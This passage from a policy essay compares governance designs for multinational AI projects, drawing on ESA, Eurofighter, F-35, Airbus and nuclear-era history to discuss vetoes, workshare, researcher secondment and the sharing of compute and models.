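| One vote per state | Small members' fear that a rich partner will dictate | The main payer's fear that others will give away its lead |
| Votes by payment | The main payer's fear of losing control | Partners' fear that a lead in money becomes a lead in AI |
| Lead nation with tiers | The leader's fear of leaks and of being outvoted | Partners' fear of the leader, and of partners in higher tiers |

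Belfield responds that partners can always leave. Threatening to leave gives them some leverage while the project still needs their chips, energy and researchers. They have much less leverage once they have paid their share and let their own AI companies fall behind, which is when a government that fears the United States will most need protection. Allies that accept the F-35 model would do well to get their important guarantees in writing before they pay.

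### Keeping governments away from the engineers

Leicht would take many decisions away from the governments. His middle-power project would look like a private AI company. The coalition would choose perhaps seven founders of various nationalities to lead it, based on their research judgement and ability to build large organisations. Each member government would appoint a "czar", a senior politician with a team of policy experts. The czars would explain the project to their governments and warn the founders when they came close to something a government could not accept. They would have no part in the technical work.

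Governments outside the coalition could buy guaranteed access, at a tier below membership, but not full voting rights. Leicht wants to keep the number of voters small so that the project can still make decisions.

This should work well for most technical choices. Ministers should not pick the number of layers in a neural network, and few would want to. But the founders might decide to concentrate on models that find flaws in computer networks. Engineers might choose this because the results are easy to check, which makes training simpler, but a nervous member would see it as a decision to build a weapon. A good czar would notice in time, but the warning helps only if the czar's government can then stop or change the work.

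The separation therefore suits a coalition whose members mostly trust one another, the kind Leicht proposes. In a project led by the United States, partners would probably want a short list of capabilities the engineers could not pursue without a vote.

### What vetoes cost in time

The strongest practical argument against vetoes is that a project that must catch up with the best AI companies, or stay ahead of a rival, cannot wait for nine cabinets to meet. MacAskill lists bureaucracy and falling behind among the drawbacks of any international project, and he defends the American majority partly because it allows faster decisions.

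How many proposals fail depends heavily on how many members must object to block one. Suppose each of nine founders independently objects to 10 percent of all proposals. If every founder has a veto, only 39 percent of proposals pass. If the United States can block alone but the others can block only in a group of four, about 90 percent pass. Allies often share objections, so the figures for an actual project would differ, but the gap between the two rules would remain large.

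Delay harms a project even when the proposal eventually passes. Intelsat's interim rules set a waiting period of 60 days, about two thirds of the three months by which China's best open model trailed the best public American models in early December 2026. A project would struggle to keep a lead of that size if it had to wait this long many times.

Intelsat gives some reassurance. Its committee made most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought, and its first satellite went up in April 1965, eight months after the agreement. But Comsat had ordered that satellite before the agreement existed, so the voting rules don't explain the quick launch. The members aimed for basic global coverage in late 1967 and didn't reach it until 1969. There is no sign that votes caused the delay.

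A single decision-maker does not guarantee speed. No partner had a veto over the F-35 programme, but Belfield admits that it has become notorious for delays and cost overruns.

Members do not always want speed, either. One of MacAskill's main reasons for a joint project is that it could slow down at dangerous moments, if only for a few months. A veto over deployment helps with that, while a veto over research budgets does little to help and lets every member demand concessions in exchange for its approval.

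The value of the partners' vetoes depends on what happens when the members fail to agree. If training continues until a majority stops it, the United States can keep it going alone under MacAskill's rules, and the partners cannot use their vetoes to stop it. If each new stage of training needs fresh approval, four worried founders can halt it. The United States would resist that rule because it would be paying half the cost of idle data centres. A compromise in the style of Intelsat would let the four founders impose a pause that expires after a fixed time. They could use the pause to look for dangers and bargain over terms, but a partner that still felt threatened when it expired would have no vote left to use.

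## Dividing contracts, sites and jobs

A government that loses a vote over a model's release may still benefit if its own firms built the model. In 1969 Britain pulled out of Airbus, then a plan for a joint European airliner, but the British company Hawker Siddeley stayed on as a contractor to design and build the wings. Britain rejoined ten years later, and Airbus still makes most of its wings in Britain.

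Members therefore want the work as well as the finished product. Contracts for advanced work help a firm win later ones, so they can produce the compounding gaps that Matthews warned about.

Some evidence suggests that joint work strengthens the firms that do it. The UK Space Agency's *Evaluating the benefits of the UK's investments in the European Space Agency* estimates that £1 million of contracts raised a British firm's turnover by 8.2 percent on average and its research jobs by 6.1 percent. The effect on jobs peaked three to five years after the contract began. Firms also spent more of their own money on research, but that effect disappeared within ten years. The study describes its estimates as uncertain, and firms that win contracts may be the ones that were about to grow anyway. The findings suggest that a partner with a larger share of the work can gain a lead that lasts several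 years, though perhaps not permanently.

### How the European Space Agency shares out contracts

The European Space Agency has the most explicit rule for dividing work, which it calls geographic return. Firms in each member state should receive contracts in proportion to what their government pays in. ESA measures this with a return coefficient:

return coefficient = share of the weighted value of all contracts ÷ share of all payments

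The ideal is 1. The weights depend on how technologically interesting the work is, so a euro spent on a building can count for less than one spent on a new sensor.

Suppose X, Y and Z pay 50, 30 and 20 percent of the cost of a satellite, and ESA places €1,000 million of contracts in those proportions. Half of Z's €200 million is for ground buildings, which in this example count at half their value.

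| Member | Share of payments | Contracts | Weighted value | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | €500m | €500m | 1.05 |
| Y | 30% | €300m | €300m | 1.05 |
| Z | 20% | €200m | €150m | 0.79 |

Z has its full share of the money but is still below 1 because its partners got better work. To bring Z up to 1, ESA would have to move €40 million of full-value work to it from X and Y. Z would then have 24 percent of the money while making 20 percent of the payments.

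The member states can raise the guaranteed minimum but cannot set it below 0.8, so ESA would have to act on Z's 0.79. ESA calculates the coefficients every quarter. It holds a formal review every five years and an interim review before the end of the third year. If a member seems likely to fall below the minimum, the director general must propose a remedy that takes precedence over the normal rules for placing contracts. A firm could then win work because of its location, even if a competitor elsewhere made a better offer.

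ESA used to correct shortfalls more slowly. Under the original rules, reproduced in Japanese space agency JAXA's *Annex V*, ESA reviewed returns every three years and then had a year to correct a shortfall within its normal contracting rules. It could override those rules only if the shortfall remained after that year.

In practice ESA achieves returns of 0.9 to 0.95 for all its members over five years, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”*. This must be a minimum, since the members' coefficients, weighted by payments, average 1. Britain's was 0.99 at the end of 2024, which left it €41 million short. The UK Space Agency evaluation describes this as 99 cents back for every euro, but the coefficient compares Britain's share of contracts with its share of payments. It doesn't show how much of each euro comes back, because ESA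 also spends money on its own staff and sites.

Because the average is fixed, one member's coefficient can rise only if another's falls, so governments have reason to watch their partners' contracts as closely as their own. ESA also calculates returns for each programme, and a surplus in one cannot make up for a deficit in another. It audits companies to check their nationality, looking at where they have their registered office, make decisions, do research and carry out the work.

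The rule is good at reassuring a government that its money isn't simply building up other countries' firms, but it helps less if the government fears a richer partner. ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025) shows Germany pledging €885 million for space exploration and Austria €11.9 million. If both have a coefficient of 1, German firms get about 74 times as much work. A good coefficient doesn't make a country a leader either. Britain's is almost perfect, yet the evaluation found that it has little capacity to build and test a complete mission.

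### Attempts to loosen the rule

Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, criticised geographic return in his 2024 report for the EU as making European rocket-building inefficient and slow to adapt. ESA's members had already agreed on changes as a "first step" that June, SpaceNews reported. That December, a working group proposed fewer separate return accounts and broader programmes, and ESA planned to put a revised policy to a vote at its ministerial meeting in November 2025. But two weeks after that meeting, ESA's director general still wrote that ESA would update the system (Aschbacher, 2025, *The European Space Context after ESA's 2025 Ministerial Council Meeting*).

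The members have tried a different approach, which ESA calls "fair contribution", in the European Launcher Challenge, a programme that supports new rocket companies. European Spaceflight's *Discussions Underway to Relax Geo-Return for European Launcher Challenge* explains that firms can form whatever teams they like, and governments then adjust their payments to match where the contracts went. De Selding's *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* reports that some people in the industry doubted that governments would agree to subsidise other countries' firms.

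So far the doubters look right. ESA chose five companies for the European Launcher Challenge, and governments pledged €902 million. Germany, where two of the five are based, offered €363 million of that. European Spaceflight's *Updated* reports that only €4.3 million of the German money was for the French company MaiaSpace. Germany is also paying most of the €186.9 million contract for the German firm Rocket Factory Augsburg, with some help from Britain, according to ESA's *First contracts kick off European Launcher Challenge*.

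Tying money to particular companies also has risks. ISS Tracker's *Some European Launcher Challenge funding remains in limbo* reported that nearly €140 million of the pledges had no recipient in March 2026. Governments had set some of it aside for a company that no longer existed and had never assigned the rest.

### OCCAR's longer view

France, Germany, Italy and Britain set up a joint arms agency called OCCAR in 1996. In its founding convention they gave up calculating a fair return on each programme and agreed to seek a balance across many programmes and years.

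Suppose two countries each pay half the cost of both a missile and a radar. If they insist on a fair share of the work on each product, both need factories for missiles and radars. Under OCCAR's rule, one country can build all the missiles and the other all the radars. That should be cheaper, but each country then depends on the other, and radars may turn out to have a much better future than missiles. The rule suits countries that trust each other and expect to go on working together.

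Politics still influenced contracts. OCCAR manages the A400M military transport aircraft, which seven countries ordered in 2003. European governments pressed Airbus to use a new European engine instead of a reportedly cheaper one from Pratt & Whitney Canada. Problems with the engine's control software then contributed to a delay of about four years, and in 2010 the customers agreed to provide another €3.5 billion.

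### Eurofighter and the German cut

Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain divided production of the Eurofighter according to how many aircraft each planned to buy. Italy builds the left wing and Spain the right, and each country has its own final assembly line.

After the Cold War, Germany cut its planned order from 250 aircraft to 140, while the others made smaller cuts. Applying the formula strictly would have reduced Germany's share of the work from 33 to 24 percent, which Germany refused to accept. In 1996 it agreed to take 40 more aircraft and kept 29 percent of the work.

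| | Original plan | Agreed share | After the cuts | Share by the formula | 1996 compromise | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 250 | 33% | 232 | 40% | 232 | 37% |
| Germany | 250 | 33% | 140 | 24% | 180 | 29% |
| Italy | 165 | 21% | 121 | 21% | 121 | 20% |
| Spain | 100 | 13% | 87 | 15% | 87 | 14% |

The formula's weakness is that a government can win work by promising to buy more than it wants. By the end of the third batch of orders in 2009, Germany had bought only 143 aircraft. But the others had cut their orders too, so Germany had 30 percent of the aircraft and 29 percent of the work. Britain, by contrast, had a larger share of the work (37 percent) than of the aircraft (34 percent).

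This looks like ordinary bargaining. Germany was protecting jobs and factories, and there is no sign that it gave anything up just to make Britain gain less. Such disputes can still do harm, as quarrels over work and leadership helped drive France out of the project in 1985 and helped end a later European fighter programme in 2026.

An AI project could avoid the Eurofighter problem by linking contracts to money already paid, or to chips already running, instead of to pledges.

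### Open competition in the F-35 programme

The partner countries in the F-35 fighter program have no guaranteed share of the work. Their firms compete for contracts, and Lockheed Martin chooses the bids that offer the best value. But the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2003 that Lockheed had promised some work directly to partners that worried about getting too little.

British firms make about 15 percent of each F-35 by value, although Britain plans to buy only 138 of more than 3,000 aircraft. Under Eurofighter's formula, Britain would have received less than 5 percent of the work. Britain has done very well from competition because it already had strong aerospace companies. A country with weaker ones could pay its share for decades and fall further behind, so a state that fears relative gains has good reason to dislike open competition, even if it makes the product cheaper.

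Production work also protected Turkey less than it might have expected. Turkish companies were making more than 900 F-35 parts when the United States expelled the country from the program in 2019. The United States paid to move that work, at a cost the Pentagon put at $500–600 million.

### What sharing the work costs

The defence economist Keith Hartley has a rule of thumb that the total cost of joint development rises with the square root of the number of partners. Four partners together spend twice what one would alone, so if they share the cost equally, each pays half of what it would have paid alone.

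| Equal partners | Total cost | Cost to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.33 |

Under a companion rule, development time rises with the cube root of the number of partners, so four partners take about 60 percent longer than one. That delay may be tolerable for a fighter jet, but for an AI project it could matter more than the cost.

The rule looks much worse for a partner that pays more than an equal share. With MacAskill's nine founders, a project would cost three times as much as a national one, and the United States would pay 1.56 times as much for its 52 percent share as it would for going alone.

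That is probably far too pessimistic. Hartley's rule describes projects in which every partner's industry wants a part in the design, whereas MacAskill would hire one or a few companies. Chips, which make up a large part of the bill, also cost the same however many governments pay for them.

The rule is hard to test because nobody builds the same aircraft both jointly and alone. The closest to a fair comparison may be a 2013 study of American military aircraft by the research organisation RAND. Nine years into full development, estimated costs had grown by an average of 65 percent for aircraft shared by several services and 24 percent for those built for one. This supports the idea that joint projects cost more, but it casts doubt on workshare as the main reason, since the services had no national industries to protect. Partners wanting different things from the same aircraft may raise costs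 just as much as workshare does.

The Eurofighter figures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The National Audit Office reported in 2011 that Britain would pay £3.5 billion more than it had first approved and get 72 fewer aircraft. The auditors criticised the slow and inefficient arrangements among the partners. But smaller orders also make each aircraft more expensive, and a purely British fighter would have sold in even smaller numbers.

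Defenders of geographic return point out that European firms working under it once held about 40 percent of the world market for heavy launches and satellites. Their better argument is that there might be far less money to spend without the rule. About 80 percent of what members pay ESA goes to optional programmes, and governments choose which of these to fund. In November 2025 they left €797 million of a €3.8 billion exploration programme unfunded, while Spain paid all €325 million for one part of an Earth-observation programme.

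If return rules made everything 30 percent more expensive but persuaded governments to pay 50 percent more, ESA would still get about 15 percent more done. Nobody seems to know how much more the rules actually persuade governments to pay, though. Members pledged a total of €22.3 billion at that meeting, 31 percent more than three years earlier, but they had other reasons to spend more on space, including the war in Ukraine and doubts about relying on the United States.

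### Dividing an AI project

Data centres are the easiest part of an AI project to divide. Leicht would choose some host countries because they can build quickly, others because they can build at scale, and a few for political reasons, since some finance ministries will want the investment at home. He suggests Australia, Scandinavia, Spain and Portugal for renewable power, France and Finland for nuclear power, and former industrial areas in Germany that still have large grid connections. The three million chips in his plan would need 5–6 gigawatts. If they were split equally among six sites, each site would have half a million chips and use about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces.

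The country that hosts the data centre gets construction work, tax revenue and perhaps a better electricity grid, but far less than Britain got from making Airbus wings. Building a data centre takes thousands of people, but running it takes far fewer. Much of the money goes on chips that Nvidia designs in America and a Taiwanese company makes, and the chips will be out of date within a few years. The staff who keep the machines cool also don't learn how to train a model.

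Chip orders are even less useful for dividing benefits among members. Most of the spending would leave a middle-power coalition, though members with suppliers of chipmaking machines or materials might gain indirectly. ESA's coefficient wouldn't show this outflow, because it counts only contracts that go to member states.

A single training run is difficult to divide between distant sites because the chips must repeatedly combine their results, and slow connections can leave expensive hardware idle. But Google trained the largest version of its first Gemini model across several data centres in 2023. In the same year, its researchers published DiLoCo, a method with which eight groups of chips trained a small language model while communicating 500 times less than usual. Dividing the main run just to include more countries would still add some complexity to a project in a hurry.

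Other computing work is easy to divide among sites. Each site can run finished models for users, carry out separate small experiments, or handle the practice stage of reinforcement learning, in which many copies of a model attempt tasks and send back the results. A sensible project might put its largest training runs in one or two places and spread this other work among the remaining sites.

People are harder to divide among countries than machines. Two countries can build an aircraft's wing and fuselage separately once engineers agree on exactly where the parts meet. AI research is harder to split this way because a change in the training data may call for a different model design or training method. Large AI companies have research offices in several countries, so a project doesn't need everyone in one building, but it would be a bad idea to assign the data work to one country and the model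 design to another based on what they paid.

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) suggests a more practical division for a middle-power company, which would start with "four labs, not twenty". Its members would share computing power, product strategy and pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training). National organisations would adapt the model to local languages, run it in local data centres and deal with the public. Members could later specialise in the stages they do best, such as pre-training, testing or fine-tuning.

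Specialisation would give every member something useful to do, but the jobs are not equally valuable. A Spanish team that adapts a finished model learns much less about building the next one than a French team that did the pre-training. Specialisation would therefore make the project more efficient but could also create the gap in expertise that a nervous member fears.

The problem is more extreme in Forethought's proposal. MacAskill would put half the data centres in the United States, partly to win American support and partly because electricity there is generally cheaper and easier to expand. The other eight founders would host the other half, which looks very generous given that together they would pay only 15 percent of the cost.

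But suppose the project spends as much on developing models as on data centres, and American companies do all the development. The eight partners would receive a quarter of the total spending, for a coefficient of 1.67. If data-centre spending counts at only a quarter of its value, because partners learn so little about AI from it, their coefficient drops to 0.67 and the American one is 1.73. A partner that wants investment and tax revenue can be happy with this arrangement, but one that fears American dominance would fall below ESA's minimum on the measure it cares about.

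Offices may compensate member states better than more data centres would. In November 2025, ESA signed letters of intent to look into new centres in Poland and Norway. An AI project could similarly put its safety testing in one country and its cyber-defence team in another. These offices would employ fewer people than an aircraft factory, but their staff would work directly with the models and learn things useful elsewhere.

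For EFAI, it should be enough to combine offices, computing contracts and OCCAR's practice of balancing work shares across programmes over several years, since a country that misses out on the first laboratory can get the next one. In a project with the United States, a promise of later work is worth much less if the first round might give the Americans a lead that the others can never close. The other partners would need a share of the advanced development work from the start, even if that slowed the project somewhat.

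## Researchers who take knowledge home

Many joint projects get part of their staff through secondment, in which a government, university or company sends researchers to the project for a few years and then takes them back. Someone who has spent three years training models returns knowing which experiments failed and which settings mattered. A licence can cover the model, the code and the patents, but nobody can license what a researcher remembers or ask for it back.

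Much of what these researchers know is tacit, meaning that they learned it by doing and would struggle to write it down. Two member states with equal rights to a finished model may therefore differ greatly in their ability to build the next one.

### Copying a laser

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in early 1970, after two years of secrecy. The laser was neither large nor expensive, and someone who had built the simplest version could make another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later visited the five North American laboratories where the technique had come from.

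Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or one laboratory had sent people to the other. Four of the twelve transfers of know-how he traced involved a long stay. Twice, people tried to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

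In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives an example of what a visitor would notice. A laser's circuit diagram shows a big capacitor connected to the top electrode. Someone working from the diagram naturally puts the heavy capacitor on the bench, which makes the connecting lead too long for the laser to work. Someone who has seen a working laser builds a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

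Even the experts didn't always know what mattered. One laboratory gave others the impression that they had to machine the electrodes very precisely, which one group found impossible. But a British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Collins admitted that a new experimental device was probably an unusually favorable case for his argument. Know-how can also become easier to pass on. Early users of PCR, a method for copying DNA, depended on one highly skilled technician in each laboratory, but today laboratories buy a machine.

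Collins's findings on rivalry are at least as relevant to a joint project. The British universities could have saved one another time and money, but they mostly kept to themselves. Small laboratories worried that larger ones would pick up their ideas and get ahead faster. Nobody reported being refused a visit outright, but hosts showed only part of the equipment or answered questions without volunteering anything. One scientist told Collins, "I've always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

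The most helpful British laboratory was a government defence establishment that was well ahead of the universities and had little to fear from them. This fits Lieshout's view that near equals watch each other most closely. It also means a member of an AI project could obey every rule about access and still teach its partners very little.

### Know-how in weapons design

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) extended the idea to the bomb. It argued that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, part of their knowledge would be lost and a later generation would have to reinvent it. Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995) summarised the evidence. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, some of Europe's best physicists and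 Stalin's full support, but still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Much of that time was spent producing the fissile material, so poor know-how explains only part of the delay.

Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* describes how the United States founded a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952. Its staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written, but their first two tests failed. Lack of experience was not the only reason, because they had also chosen to try unfamiliar designs.

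Dennis doubts that missing know-how would stop a determined programme, though it makes early failures more likely and adds cost and time. The delay alone may worry a partner in an AI project, because leads in AI can be as short as a few months. A member that needs an extra year to learn what its partner's returning staff already know could fall a long way behind.

### The British at Los Alamos

In 1941, British scientists were ahead of the Americans in the theory of the atomic bomb. That October, President Roosevelt suggested a joint effort to Churchill, who took two months to send a cool reply. By June 1942 the Americans had overtaken the British, who had guarded their knowledge while they were ahead and soon had little to trade. Churchill then proposed to share everything equally, but Roosevelt was no longer interested. Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, counts the slow reply among Churchill's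 graver errors.

In January 1943 American officials began sharing information with the British and Canadians only in areas where they could help the atomic bomb project. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 allowed wider sharing again, but it let the American president decide what commercial benefit Britain could get from the work after the war. The Americans also kept Wallace Akers, who ran the British programme, off a joint technical committee because he came from the chemical company ICI. They were worried about commercial competition from Britain rather than a military threat.

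Fakley (1983), in *The British Mission*, counts 19 people on the British team at Los Alamos and about 35 on the one at Berkeley. Six of the 19 led joint groups. The Americans admitted the Los Alamos team to most of the laboratory but kept it out of the groups that prepared plutonium and studied its chemistry and metallurgy.

In August 1946, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act (the McMahon Act), which forbade sharing nuclear information with any other country. British scientists still at Los Alamos lost access to reports they had been using freely, including some they had just written. The last of them left in April 1947. A government that sends its best researchers abroad also may not get them back. Carson Mark, who had come to Los Alamos as a Canadian government employee, stayed and ran the laboratory's theoretical division until 1973.

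Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952. William Penney, a veteran of Los Alamos, led the work. Fakley, a British defence official, writes that nobody disputes how much Britain gained from the wartime mission. Lee agrees that the mission's scientists had privileged access, but notes that they brought the knowledge home in fragments and had to work hard to apply it. One important gap was in plutonium metallurgy, where the Americans had shut them out.

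Britain, with experienced people, took almost six years to build a bomb, while the Soviet Union took four with stolen documents. This doesn't show that documents are more useful than people, because Stalin gave his programme far greater resources, and money and priority may well have mattered more than either. The returning scientists probably spared Britain many false starts that it could not easily have afforded.

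The American law did not keep Britain behind for long. According to Fakley, when the two countries resumed full cooperation in 1958, they found that their weapons had developed along remarkably similar lines. The United States had made an ally repeat expensive work, and that work made Britain a partner worth sharing knowledge with.

### The French from Montreal

Several French refugees spent the war at a British-Canadian nuclear laboratory in Montreal, which worried the Americans a good deal. Hans von Halban, its first director, visited his former chief Frédéric Joliot-Curie in newly liberated Paris in late 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, then had him barred from nuclear work and from leaving North America for a year.

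Others went home and joined the atomic energy commission that France founded in October 1945. Lew Kowarski led the construction of Canada's first reactor and then of France's first, which started up in December 1948. Bertrand Goldschmidt had worked with American plutonium chemists in Chicago before he went to Montreal, and his team extracted France's first plutonium in 1949.

The scientists who returned to France seem to have mattered more than any papers, because they had already done very similar work in North America. But part of the knowledge they brought back had started in France, where Joliot-Curie's group had been among the world's leaders in nuclear research before the war. The Montreal laboratory did not design weapons, and France first tested a bomb in February 1960. By then, any help from Montreal was a small part of a large national effort.

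### A. Q. Khan and Urenco

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded the Urenco consortium around 1970 to enrich uranium for power stations. From 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for an Amsterdam engineering firm that was a contractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. He was never on Urenco's staff, but in 1974 he spent about two weeks at the enrichment site in Almelo translating German documents, and saw more than his clearance allowed. His employer moved him to less sensitive work in October 1975, and he left for Pakistan that December.

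Khan took home designs and the names of Urenco's suppliers. Pakistan then bought equipment from companies across Europe, and its engineers spent years getting the plant to work. Khan knew how to read the designs and whom to call, which certainly helped, but he had never run an enrichment plant. The documents and purchases probably contributed more than his experience.

Dennis, relying on news reports, adds that China apparently gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. This help seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb, because Pakistani scientists still had to learn how to build one. Khan's network later sold equipment and documents to Libya, which had far fewer engineers than Pakistan who could use them. Libya had enriched no uranium by the time it gave up its programme in 2003.

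Better control of who read which documents might have stopped Khan. A quota on Pakistani staff would not have, because Pakistan was not a member and he came in through a contractor.

### How projects choose and restrict their staff

A national quota reserves posts for each member, which reassures governments that their own people will learn something and stops one partner from taking all the posts. The agreement behind ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, has a looser rule, under which managers hire on qualifications but also spread posts among the members in relation to what they contribute. Europe pays about 45 percent of the construction cost but supplies well over half of the staff, perhaps because a Korean or American engineer has to move much further. Reserving posts does little for a government that can't persuade good people to take them.

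The length of postings also affects how much knowledge goes home. If a member has forty posts and each posting lasts two years, twenty people return every year. If each lasts eight years, only five return, though each knows a lot more. A member that wants to build up its own industry would probably prefer something in between, while a partner that fears this would prefer very long postings.

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, has little reason to worry about researchers taking knowledge home, because its convention rules out military work and commits it to making its results public. It hires most of its roughly 2,500 staff from member and associate states, but more than 10,000 other scientists use the laboratory while working for institutes elsewhere, and they are supposed to take back what they learn. When CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024, around 500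 people at Russian institutes lost their access, but Russians who worked for institutes in other countries could keep theirs.

Urenco's technology has obvious military uses, and people need a government security clearance to work with its details. Vetting can reveal debts, false histories and contacts with foreign intelligence. It does not stop a loyal researcher from going home as planned and using what they learned for their own government, which is what states worried about relative gains fear.

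Compartments limit what each person can learn. A project divides its work into parts and tells staff only what they need for their own part. But a member with many people can put the parts back together at home. Suppose a project has ten compartments and assigns staff to them at random:

| Staff a member sends | Compartments its staff see, on average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 6.5 |
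| 20 | 8.8 |
| 40 | 9.9 |

Without compartments, even two people could learn something about all ten parts. With compartments, a member that sends two people sees less than a fifth of the work, while a member that sends forty still sees nearly all of it. Compartments therefore widen the gap between large and small members if members that pay more get more posts. A small member might do better to ask for broad access for a few people than for a larger quota.

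Dividing a project into compartments also slows the work down. The physicist Richard Feynman ran a group of young technicians at Los Alamos who did calculations without knowing what they were for. They solved three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to explain the purpose, they solved nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate. They had also improved their methods, and this is a single anecdote, so it isn't grounds for expecting ninefold gains elsewhere. Feynman also recalled that workers at another site were storing nuclear material unsafely because nobody had told them about the danger.

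The break with Britain also kept American engineers from using some British proposals for a uranium plant. By the time British experts met the engineers designing it in late 1943, the schedule was too tight for major changes. In an AI project, compartments could similarly keep the people testing a model from learning about a dangerous result that another team had already seen.

A project can also restrict where its staff work afterwards. Such a rule makes sense for a researcher who wants to join a private competitor, but much less for one on secondment, whose employer expects them back and will want to use what they learned. The government that benefits from that knowledge would also have to enforce the restriction. Members could agree to keep returning staff away from military AI for two years, but a partner would have trouble checking what those staff tell colleagues in conversation.

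### Hiring from the leading AI companies

AI researchers change employers often, and Leicht calls hiring them a form of "somewhat legal industrial espionage". Researchers who move take their methods with them, so the leading companies struggle to keep secrets from one another for long. A middle-power project could catch up by recruiting many researchers who already know what works.

He would budget about $65 billion over four years for staff, roughly 13 percent of the project's total, including about 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each and perhaps 3,000 technical staff. His figures are rough. He allows $10 billion for the senior researchers, who would cost $3–5 billion over four years at those salaries. The technical staff would cost about $40 billion, or $3.3 million a year each, because a public project has to pay in cash what American companies pay in shares. He also sets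 aside $10 billion to compensate recruits for the shares they would lose by leaving their companies.

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, are more optimistic about recruitment. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and they think a coalition could "call home" many of them. But that count includes people who might never move back, such as a Canadian who has lived in California for fifteen years. Citations also reflect the influence of published ideas, whereas a project most needs people who have recently trained a very large model, and companies publish little about how they do that.

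Leicht himself thinks this route is closing, because companies increasingly separate their teams and a recruit therefore knows less about other teams' work. Press reports support him. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted staff access to information about new models and algorithms, and that some employees could discuss one project only with colleagues who had been told about it. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was keeping some of its British staff from joining competitors for up to a year. But California, where many of the leading companies are based, generally refuses to enforce such restrictions.

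If METR is right that Anthropic has doubled its pace, a researcher's knowledge now goes as stale in one year away as it used to in about two. A joint project could likewise require departing staff to wait a short time and then let them work anywhere, without trying to control them for life.

Governments have begun to treat AI researchers as assets that a rival could gain. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The American order of June 2026 went further by covering even Anthropic's own foreign staff.

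Limits based on nationality would badly hurt the United States. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. A rule that excluded them from a US-led project would slow the project down and send some of them to work for the rival it was meant to hold back. Members would lose less by restricting only a few sensitive posts.

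### When AI agents do much of the work

All of this assumes the knowledge is in people's heads. In *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026), Infobae reported that Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work of its AI model instead of writing code line by line. Anyone with access to a good model can now draw on programming skills that once took researchers years to learn.

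This could make returning researchers less important. An agent that runs thousands of experiments leaves records of what it tried, so a project can store and copy knowledge that used to be tacit. A model may also learn to make good research decisions without anyone being able to explain how. In that case the know-how would still be hard to write down, but a member could copy it by copying the weights, which was not possible with the know-how of Penney or Kowarski.

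For now, though, AI agents may concentrate valuable know-how in fewer people. Leicht says that people in a leading laboratory mostly come up with ideas and take meetings, while agents write and run the code. Nuclear weapons design was similar decades ago. American laboratories simulated explosions with programs of up to a million lines, but designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi emphatically that the programs had not replaced human judgement. The country had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers.

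The comparison overstates the advantage of human experts, because those programs only calculated what designers asked for. Today's models also propose and test ideas. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. If that growth continues, the few people whose judgement matters most may soon lose their advantage.

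A quota based on total headcount would not account for this concentration. In Leicht's plan, the founders and senior researchers make up about 5 percent of the staff. A member could fill a tenth of all posts, about 315, without having anyone in the small group that decides which experiments to run. A government worried about its partners should therefore care more about two places in that group than about fifty elsewhere.

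Returning staff would also lose access to their best tools. Leicht points out that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models, and he would set aside $3 billion to buy access to foreign agents during the project's first 18 months. However much they remember, a researcher who has spent three years directing the project's agents will get much less done at home with weaker ones.

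## Dividing computing time, model access and inventions

Researchers who return home could keep using the project's best agents if their government had a right to the model and enough processors to run it. Members have to divide these two things differently. Processor time used by a German team is unavailable to anyone else, but a Dutch team can use the same trained model, or the same cheaper training method, without taking anything away from the Germans.

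Members must ration computing time even if they trust each other completely, but a member that withholds a discovery does so by choice. Suppose A finds a method that would be worth 5 to B, and B's use of it would cost A nothing. If A's sensitivity coefficient (k) is zero, it will license the method for any fee. With k = 0.5 it wants at least 1.25, and with k = 1 about 1.67. A fee of 2.5 satisfies A however large k is, because both then gain equally. If A refuses even that fee, it probably doesn't believe that money can make up for what B might do with the method.

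A model falls between computing time and inventions in how easily members can share it. Copying the weights takes almost no resources, but every answer the model generates uses processor time, so a member with a right to the model but no chips can do very little with it.

### How governments share out time on large facilities

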